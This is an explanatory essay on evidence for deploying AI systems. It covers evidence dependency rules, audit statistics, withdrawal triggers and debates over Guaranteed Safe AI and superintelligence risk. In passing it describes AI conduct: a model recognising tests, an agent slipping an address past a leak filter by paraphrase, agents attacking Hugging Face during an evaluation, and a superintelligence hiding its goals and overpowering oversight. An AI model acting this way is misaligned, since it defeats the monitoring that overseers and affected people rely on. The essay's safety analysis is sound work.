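The owner also lists the components that the evidence depends on and grades each as critical, relevant or peripheral. When someone changes a component, the response depends on its grade and the size of the change.

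| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation until a set deadline, but not new decisions or more authority for the system. If the evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes "unresolved", which does not count as safe under R-BED. The person responsible must reconsider any authorisation that depends on evidence that is invalid or needs a retest.

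### A new payment tool

Suppose the retailer wants to give its agent a tool for paying refunds in store credit. The rules below are Srivastava's, but the example and its grades are invented.

| Evidence | Dependency on the payment tools | Effect of a major change |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 replayed tickets without a wrong refund | Critical | Invalid |
| Engineers' check that no ticket can cost more than $100 | Critical | Invalid |
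| A trial in which auditors caught planted wrong refunds | Relevant | Retest |
| A check that the agent handles at most 250,000 tickets | None | No effect |

The maximum expected loss of $25,000 in the safety case depends on three sub-claims, and two of them have now lost their evidence. The old evidence still applies to the old configuration, so the retailer can keep using the existing agent while it tests a copy with the new tool on shadow traffic. Calling the change minor would not get the tool into use any sooner, because evidence that needs a retest can't justify giving the agent new authority.

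Leaving out a dependency is a more dangerous mistake. Suppose the engineers listed only the card-payment software as a dependency of the $100 limit. The new tool doesn't change that software, so their evidence still holds according to the table. But store credit doesn't pass through that software, so the agent could now give a customer $5,000 of it. R-BED treats a missing dependency as a defect in the record, but someone still has to notice that it's missing.

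Engineers can find such dependencies in ordinary software by tracing the path of a payment, but they can't do this for the model. The model reads the new tool's description with every ticket, so the description could affect tickets that have nothing to do with store credit. The retailer should therefore grade evidence about the agent's behaviour as critically dependent on everything the model reads. As a result, R-BED will save it a good deal of retesting on its ordinary software but much less on the model.

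Careful people may grade the same dependency differently. Srivastava's example is also an invented refund agent, with a separate server that should block refunds over a limit whatever the model writes. He still lists the model as a critical dependency of the evidence that the limit holds, so a major model change invalidates that evidence. This is cautious, since a new model might find a way around the server, but an engineer who had read the server's code might reasonably have chosen a lower grade.

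Srivastava says that no part of R-BED has been empirically validated. He describes the evidence records and the rules for limiting an agent's authority and for setting monitoring priorities as proposals, and the entries in his table as illustrative defaults. He also lists seven untested hypotheses, including that reviewers will agree on the status of evidence and that teams have the resources to keep the records. The rules don't cover the combined effect of many patches, so he suggests that companies set their own limit on accumulated changes.

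### Medical devices and aircraft

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have longer experience of deciding when a change requires new evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to an AI medical device when it approves the device itself. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, the plan must also include a protocol with acceptance criteria and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

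*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. The program helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its developers could retrain it without a new submission to the FDA, but the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without it who test negative). The developers also had to train and test it on different patients, and check that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

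These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%).

Under American aviation rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. All other changes are major. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that regulators would have to investigate almost the whole design again. Otherwise, the manufacturer can usually keep relying on earlier approvals for the parts the change doesn't affect.

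This resembles R-BED, but aircraft engineers can often use physics to work out what a change will affect, though even they can miss something. Boeing's early safety analysis of new software on the 737 MAX assumed the software could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key certification engineers at the aviation regulator said afterwards they had not known about the revision.

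The FDA's approach suits trained models better, because the developer doesn't have to predict the effect of a change before testing it. But Fibresolve's original targets still made sense after its update because its task hadn't changed, whereas a store-credit tool gives the refund agent a new task. The retailer could therefore approve in advance any rewording of the instructions that passes a test on 3,000 fresh tickets, but require a new decision for every new tool.

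It should also limit the number of attempts. A version with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing that test. If employees try 20 such versions, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

### What surveillance of medical devices has found

Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices that the FDA approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 9.0% had a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning a study planned in advance to track how the device performs after release. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes the review's source material as the manufacturers' summaries of the evidence supporting approval, so the 9.0% is the share of those summaries that contained such a study.

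Manufacturers may have monitored more than 9.0% of the devices, because a company can monitor a device without describing this in its approval documents. But outsiders usually can't tell from those documents whether anyone planned to check that the original evidence still held.

Reports of harm are a poor way to tell whether the evidence still holds after release. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, so some of the recalled devices must have had no such reports. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI, but this may partly reflect poor reporting. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that much of the information in the FDA's database of adverse events was missing, vague or misleading.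 The database also did not cover some of the most significant risks of AI devices, such as unrepresentative training data.

### How quickly monitoring can detect a change

The retailer can collect better data by auditing randomly chosen tickets. Suppose the agent's usual rate of wrong refunds is 0.03% and the retailer wants to know if it doubles. In 30,000 audited tickets, it should expect 9 wrong refunds at the usual rate and 18 at the doubled rate. If it treats 15 or more as an alarm, then by the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events,

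$$\Pr(X \ge 15 \mid 9) \approx 0.04, \qquad \Pr(X \ge 15 \mid 18) \approx 0.79.$$

An unchanged agent will set off a false alarm about 4% of the time, and the retailer will detect a doubled failure rate about 79% of the time. The retailer needs more tickets to reach the same accuracy for rarer failures.

| Usual failure rate | Tickets to audit | Time at 1,000 audits a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | About a week |
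| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 weeks |
| 0.03% | 30,000 | 30 weeks |
| 0.001% | 900,000 | 17 years |

The calculation assumes the retailer already knows the usual rate. If it has to estimate the rate from an earlier audit of the same size, it needs about 62,000 tickets in each audit to detect a doubling from 0.03%.

Such a large audit may not be worthwhile. At $5 a ticket, checking 30,000 tickets costs $150,000. If the failure rate doubles, the 300 extra wrong refunds a year cost $120,000 at $400 each, so the retailer would spend more on the audit than it would lose to the extra refunds in a year.

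Larger changes are easier to detect. If the rate rises tenfold, to 0.3%, an audit of 1,000 tickets has about an 80% chance of finding two or more wrong refunds. But if the retailer runs this audit weekly and treats two or more wrong refunds as an alarm, it has about an 86% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold to three cuts this to about 17%, and the retailer still has about an 82% chance of detecting the tenfold rise within two weeks.

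The retailer can also monitor the types of tickets coming in. If the share of disputes doubles from 2% to 4%, the retailer can detect the change with similar reliability from about 450 tickets, which arrive in four hours. Software can sort the tickets by type, so nobody has to audit them. This would warn the retailer early that operating conditions have changed, but it wouldn't show whether the agent has started to handle the same kinds of ticket differently.

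### The blind spot after successful tests

A company that follows the rule described earlier and releases high-scoring changes without a live trial no longer learns how customers respond to them. These changes are also the most likely to be affected if developers find ways to raise the grader's scores without helping customers.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period and accepts at most a 10% risk that a released change brings no benefit. From the seventh period on, large improvements in the offline test no longer bring customers the expected benefits. The company still releases about 19 changes per period on test results alone, but about six of them (31%) now bring no benefit. The remaining live trials look almost normal, and a statistical monitor that uses only those trials detects the problem in 1.7% of runs.

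More sophisticated analysis of the same trials can't remove the blind spot. Schultzberg proves that live results for changes with middling scores are compatible with any share of the high-scoring changes being useless, from none to all.

Random audits provide the missing information. When the simulated company also runs live trials on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise release on test results alone, the same kind of monitor detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods. The average number of useless or harmful releases after the break falls from 59 to 23. The audited changes must be chosen at random, because developers may otherwise pick the ones they expect to do well. The trials can run alongside the release, so they don't have to delay it.

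The simulated company audits about eight changes per period, or about 27 over 3.5 periods. A retailer that releases ten changes a year would need almost seven years to audit that many if it audited the same share of its changes. It should run a live trial of every change and measure the same outcome each time, such as the share of tickets resolved.

The same blind spot can arise with individual tickets. If employees review only the tickets that the agent marks as doubtful, they will never see its mistakes on the tickets it doesn't mark. A random sample of all tickets would include some of those mistakes.

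### When to withdraw the system

Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on the results. Konrad and colleagues want deployers to state the triggers for withdrawal in advance, name the person who decides, and record how long it takes to act. Srivastava suggests some default triggers. If a serious or irreversible harm occurs, the company stops the system until it has reviewed the case. If a safeguard against such a harm fails a retest, the decision goes to a higher authority, and the system stops if there is no other safeguard. Repeated near misses require a repair and an independent retest.

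These defaults can conflict with the risk a company has already accepted. In the earlier calculation, the retailer broke even at 30 address leaks a year. If it accepts that rate but stops the agent after every leak, it will stop the agent about once every 12 days. A trigger of two leaks in a week would stop an agent at the accepted rate about one week in nine. A trigger of four would stop that agent only about once in six or seven years, and would have about an 83% chance of stopping an agent with ten times the accepted rate in its first week. If the retailer finds four leaks intolerable, it should have accepted a rate below 30 a year.

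The retailer also needs a fallback. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but a retailer that has dismissed the employees who answered tickets can't replace its agent that quickly. It should keep enough trained staff to take over, or at least keep the previous version available.

Since withdrawal can't undo earlier harm, the speed of the response matters. Srivastava breaks the value of monitoring into three probabilities: $d$, that someone detects a failure; $t$, that they then act in time; and $c$, that their action contains it. If contained failures cause no harm, and the others are as likely to cause harm as before, monitoring reduces the expected harm to

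$$1 - d\,t\,c$$

of its previous level. Suppose auditors detect 90% of wrong refunds, act in time on 80% of those and successfully cancel half of these payments. They prevent $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 36\%$ of the harm. Holding each payment for a day before sending it would raise both $t$ and $c$.

When auditors discover an address leak only after the message has gone out, $t$ is zero, however good they are at finding leaks. Srivastava recommends classifying an agent's actions by how easily people can reverse them, and deciding at which level a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. Looking up an order would be at the lowest level, paying a refund in the middle, and sending a stranger someone's address at the highest.

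The retailer therefore needs a safeguard that acts before the agent sends a message, such as a filter that blocks messages containing other customers' addresses. The blocked messages also give early warning. If the filter catches 95% of attempted leaks, it will block about 19 for every one that gets through, so the retailer can stop the agent when blocked attempts increase instead of waiting for leaks. But the warning covers only leaks that the filter can recognise. If the agent writes "the blue house opposite the station" instead of the address, the filter may neither block the message nor record an attempt.

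## Can testing justify deployment when failure would be catastrophic?

The retailer would survive any mistake its refund agent is likely to make, and could learn from it. Suppose instead that a water company wants an AI system to run the treatment works for a city of two million people. The system would choose the doses of chlorine and other chemicals, and a bad enough mistake could poison much of the city. Here is the strongest argument that tests could never justify deploying it.

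1. If a failure would be catastrophic, people should accept only a very low probability of it.
2. No practical number of tests can show that the probability is that low.
3. People may not be able to correct the system after its first catastrophic failure.
4. In use, a capable system will meet conditions that no test contained.
5. Test results can't justify a conclusion about those conditions without a theory that covers them.
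6. So testing without such a theory can't justify deployment.

The company might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mass poisoning in ten years. By the rule of three, it would need about 300,000 years of operation without a poisoning to show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low. Running a thousand simulated treatment works at once would cut the time to 300 years, but only if the simulations were as varied as reality.

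Under the third premise, developers cannot learn from each failure as aircraft makers have learned from crashes, because a failure could kill the investigators or leave the system beyond human control. As for the fourth, attackers look for inputs that testers missed, and a model may recognise a test. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself, so developers should assume that conditions will change.

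### A theory of the device

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a device can have a valid safety case only if engineers have a theory that predicts what the device will do with any given input, and have validated that theory by testing. For Worden, the main purpose of a test is to support the theory, which then covers untested cases.

He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but any other entry in the table could be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because its designers can prove from how it works that it will multiply any two numbers correctly. A theory can also leave out a great deal and still be useful. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it hardly ever leaves its rails, so its safety case doesn't have to cover how it would behave in fields or on beaches.

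Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table. The only theory of such a network would be a list of its billions of connection weights, and the only way to get a prediction from the list would be to run the network. He concludes that a network that passes a test has passed that test "and nothing more".

This is too strong. If testers draw the 120 pairs at random from those that users will enter, the table's failure rate is probably no more than 2.5%, wherever the table came from. That could be good enough for a quiz game, but not for a city's water supply. Having billions of parts also doesn't rule out a simple theory. A list of the position and speed of every molecule in a gas would be just as unmanageable, yet physicists can predict the gas's pressure from a few measurements. Nobody has a comparable law for the behaviour of trained models, but Worden hasn't shown that one is impossible.

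Worden accepts some uses of neural networks, such as a self-driving taxi that drives more safely than people and that nobody can sabotage. The safety argument must cover the whole system, including an outer "sandbox" that can block the network's proposed actions. To recognise harmful proposals, the sandbox often needs to predict how people will behave, and Worden admits that theories of human behaviour are far weaker than those of physics.

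### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a theory, mainly of the system's surroundings. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand bridges better.

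Their programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. For the treatment works, it would include how chlorine mixes and breaks down at different flows and temperatures.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that the chlorine concentration stays between two limits.
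- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each command before the pumps carry it out. A specification is often harder to write than in this example. Engineers can measure chlorine, but nobody has a precise definition of "harmful advice" from a chatbot. If developers use a rough substitute, a capable system may satisfy the substitute and still do harm.

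### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest, in a 2025 book with this title. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, break the argument down into four claims:

- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
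- Its goals will not be compatible with human survival, because developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces.
- It will be able to overpower human oversight.
- The first lethal failure will be final, and there will be no usable warning because the system will hide its goals until people have lost control.

If these claims are true, tests on a weaker system can't show what a stronger one will do once it is able to win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

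They propose an international treaty that would ban building superintelligence and any work that materially advances towards it. They think a deployment decision comes too late, since a dangerous enough system could escape while its developer was still testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which shows that testing can harm outsiders. People could still investigate the attack afterwards, so it is not an example of a final failure.

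### A proof also depends on tests

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that a proof is only as good as its world model, which itself needs testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that shows how much this matters. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system that engineers have proved safe according to the model will stay safe for $n$ steps with probability at least

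$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If the treatment system makes one decision a minute, it will make about 5.3 million in ten years. Keeping the total risk to 1 in 10,000 means the world model can be wrong in at most about 1 in 53 billion decisions. Showing this by comparing the model with the real treatment plant alone would take the same 300,000 years as testing the AI system.

Defenders can answer, using Worden's point about testing a theory, that the equations for flow and chemistry have already passed tests in many other places. The world model can also be conservative, for example by allowing for any water demand within wide limits instead of predicting it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. The company could also authorise the system for one day at a time, so that each proof has to cover only that day.

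These answers work well for pipes and chemicals, but less well for people. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a plan needs to succeed in only one way, while a guarantee must cover every way the system could cause harm. Even if the AI has such a model, people may not be able to read it.

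The 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes how engineers used formal verification, which proves properties of software mathematically, on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They could rule out certain programming errors, but not a faulty transistor or a problem with the landing itself. The essay cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

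### Narrow claims and limited access

A partial theory may be enough to prove a narrow claim. It is much easier to prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens than to prove that any new sequence it makes will be harmless. According to the essay, proving the broader claim would require simulating whole human bodies, with some 36 trillion cells each, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A reader commented that the essay criticises the broad claim and neglects the narrow ones that Dalrymple and colleagues also make. That is a fair objection, but a synthesiser that can't make smallpox might still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list of known pathogens.

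The water company could also limit what the system can do, as the retailer does with its refund limit. It could install a chlorine pump that can't deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed, but the system could still add too little chlorine, which lets bacteria survive. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on these proposals, supports AI-built tools and software that come with proofs, but argues that they can't replace work on the safety of AI itself.

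Worden can accept most of this, as can Dalrymple and colleagues. In Worden's example, rails make a locomotive safer, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect partial successes such as verified sensors and remote off switches to be useful on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that limits protect only against the routes to harm that people have thought of. For example, a superintelligence might persuade an employee to fit a bigger pump. This objection is serious for any system that can outwit the engineers, but much weaker for one that can only choose chemical doses.

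### The costs of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose an advanced AI system would halve deaths from cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year. Each year of delay would then mean 5 million more deaths. If deploying the system could also kill all 8 billion people, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced that risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. This threshold would be lower if we counted future generations and higher if we counted the system's other benefits.

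Defenders of a ban also point out that people can reverse a decision to wait, but not extinction. Barrett and colleagues note that a country could leave the treaty and start again, although it might by then have fallen behind countries that never joined. But if researchers learn nothing during the delay, or less careful developers carry on, people lose the benefits and gain little safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue instead that once researchers have written good specifications and built good verifiers, they can reuse them, so each new system should take less effort to check. Until those exist, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to use the best methods available, including tests.

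### Levels of uncertainty

Barrett and colleagues take an intermediate position. They think the evidence people can reasonably ask for depends on whether the system exists and how far anyone can test it. Of the examples in this table, only superintelligence is theirs.

| Kind of system | Example | What can support a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and engineers can test it directly | The chlorine pump | Measurements of the system, with known margins of error |
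| Exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | The refund agent | Tests, experience with similar systems, and well-established theory for going beyond the tests, with the remaining doubt stated |
| Doesn't exist yet, but is of a known kind | A new airliner | Earlier models, tests of components, established theory and engineering practice |
| Unlike anything built before | A superintelligence | Analogies, historical comparisons and theoretical arguments, which experts assess by the quality of the reasoning |

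Regulators often make important decisions about systems that nobody has built yet, such as new designs of power station, so a decision can sometimes be justified without direct tests. But with a completely new kind of system, nobody can check the conclusion or the argument against experience.

Barrett and colleagues recommend designing systems and decisions to reach a level with better evidence, for example by adding controls or deploying gradually. This is sensible when the first failures will be small, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who deny that they will be. A model can also belong to two levels at once. Developers may have plenty of evidence about how often it writes faulty code, but almost none about what it would do if it could take control of their computers.

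### Simplifications that are true enough

A safety argument always simplifies. Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017), a work of philosophy, uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for statements that aren't literally true but help people understand something. For example, the ideal gas model treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. This is false of real gases, but it shows how pressure depends on temperature, and physicists know when the error becomes too large to ignore.

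The water company's engineers might likewise assume that chlorine mixes instantly in a tank. This could be accurate enough for predicting the daily average but not for the first minutes after a large dose, and they can sample the tank to find out. Barrett and colleagues want the people who write a safety case to list such simplifications and ask whether each is accurate enough for the decision. Nobody can measure the error for a superintelligence, so the main task is to examine the simplifications themselves.

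### Testing the person who decides

Barrett and colleagues worry that managers will approve safety cases they don't understand, because they are in a hurry or because an AI system wrote the documents. They propose that the decision-maker sign a "Personal Understanding Statement", claiming that he or she understands enough to make the decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making.

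The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it. The head of the water company might have to explain the safety argument in her own words without help from an AI, or find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. She might also be asked to imagine that the decision has proved unsafe six months later and explain what she misjudged.

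The person deciding whether to deploy can rely on experts for parts she can't check, but she must say which parts and why she trusts those experts. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether the decision depends on it. If it does, she has to learn more, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide. If she still feels uneasy, she should look for the cause.

Such tests could reveal that a manager has only read the summary. But a manager who fully understands the argument could still approve a dangerous system if the argument rests on a false assumption that nobody noticed.

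### Two trials

The first trial was about RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Over 12 weeks, four people played the experts and the decision-maker, and a team leader and the method's developer supported them.

The team hoped to build on DeepMind's argument about scheming, but it covered only use inside Google and a far higher threshold of harm. RobotCorp wanted the chance of a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million to be below 1 in 10,000 over three months of using the agent. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through operation alone would take about 7,500 years without a failure. The team therefore added controls, including checks on new code and physical robot limits that the agent's code can't override.

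The draft shows how easily such a case can go wrong. It allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm from scheming but assigns all of it to harm through the robots' code, leaving nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's computers. The team says it has yet to divide the allowance. It also gave no derivation for the target of 1 in 10,000.

The team couldn't justify deployment, so it changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should pay for more controls and evidence. One concern listed under "felt unease" is that this could start an endless series of similar decisions if tests can never settle the question. The trial is therefore some evidence that the method can stop a premature deployment, but not that it can justify deployment.

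In the second trial, the researchers sketched how the method would apply to the main argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They found that the book argues far less fully for two further claims, that a treaty is the best remedy and that countries must adopt it now. They also suspected that nobody could dismiss all the serious doubts about the main argument.

They were stricter with RobotCorp than with the book. None of the four simplifications they examined in DeepMind's argument qualified as true enough. But they accepted that people should model AI systems trained by reinforcement learning as seeking power, a claim that critics of the book dispute. Calling a disputed assumption a felicitous falsehood can make it seem better supported than it is.

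Nobody took the tests of understanding that the team devised for RobotCorp, and the team did not produce a Personal Understanding Statement for the book's argument. Most of the evidence for RobotCorp's new controls did not exist, so nobody could weigh it or work out how much doubt would remain. The team also didn't compare the cost of the controls with the benefits of the agent. Barrett and colleagues say the method can be applied now, but its developer took part in the trials, and nobody compared the method with another one.

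### Where the disagreement lies

Several of the disputed premises are empirical, including whether researchers will find a simple theory of what trained models do, or build world models that are accurate enough where people are involved. Evidence can also bear on whether limits on access will hold as systems become more capable, and whether small failures will give warning before a catastrophic one. Staged release can work much as it does for the retailer if the limits hold and small failures give warning, but otherwise a good record with weaker systems may be misleading. Whether delay would make the eventual system safer is also partly an empirical question.

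Few people on either side dispute that tests alone can't establish a very low failure rate, since that claim is mostly arithmetic. They disagree about how much other knowledge can add. The answer depends on the system, because engineers understand pumps well but know very little about superintelligence.

Other parts of the argument concern acceptable risk. No experiment can show whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is low enough for a city's water, whether the company may accept that risk on behalf of two million people, or how many lives lost to delay would justify a small risk to everyone.

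People also disagree about what to do when nobody can estimate the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid the system until its developers can show that it is safe, while someone more concerned about the drawbacks of delay may want evidence of danger before forbidding it. With a superintelligence, neither side may be able to meet the other's standard of proof, so whether the system is deployed could depend on which side has to prove its case.
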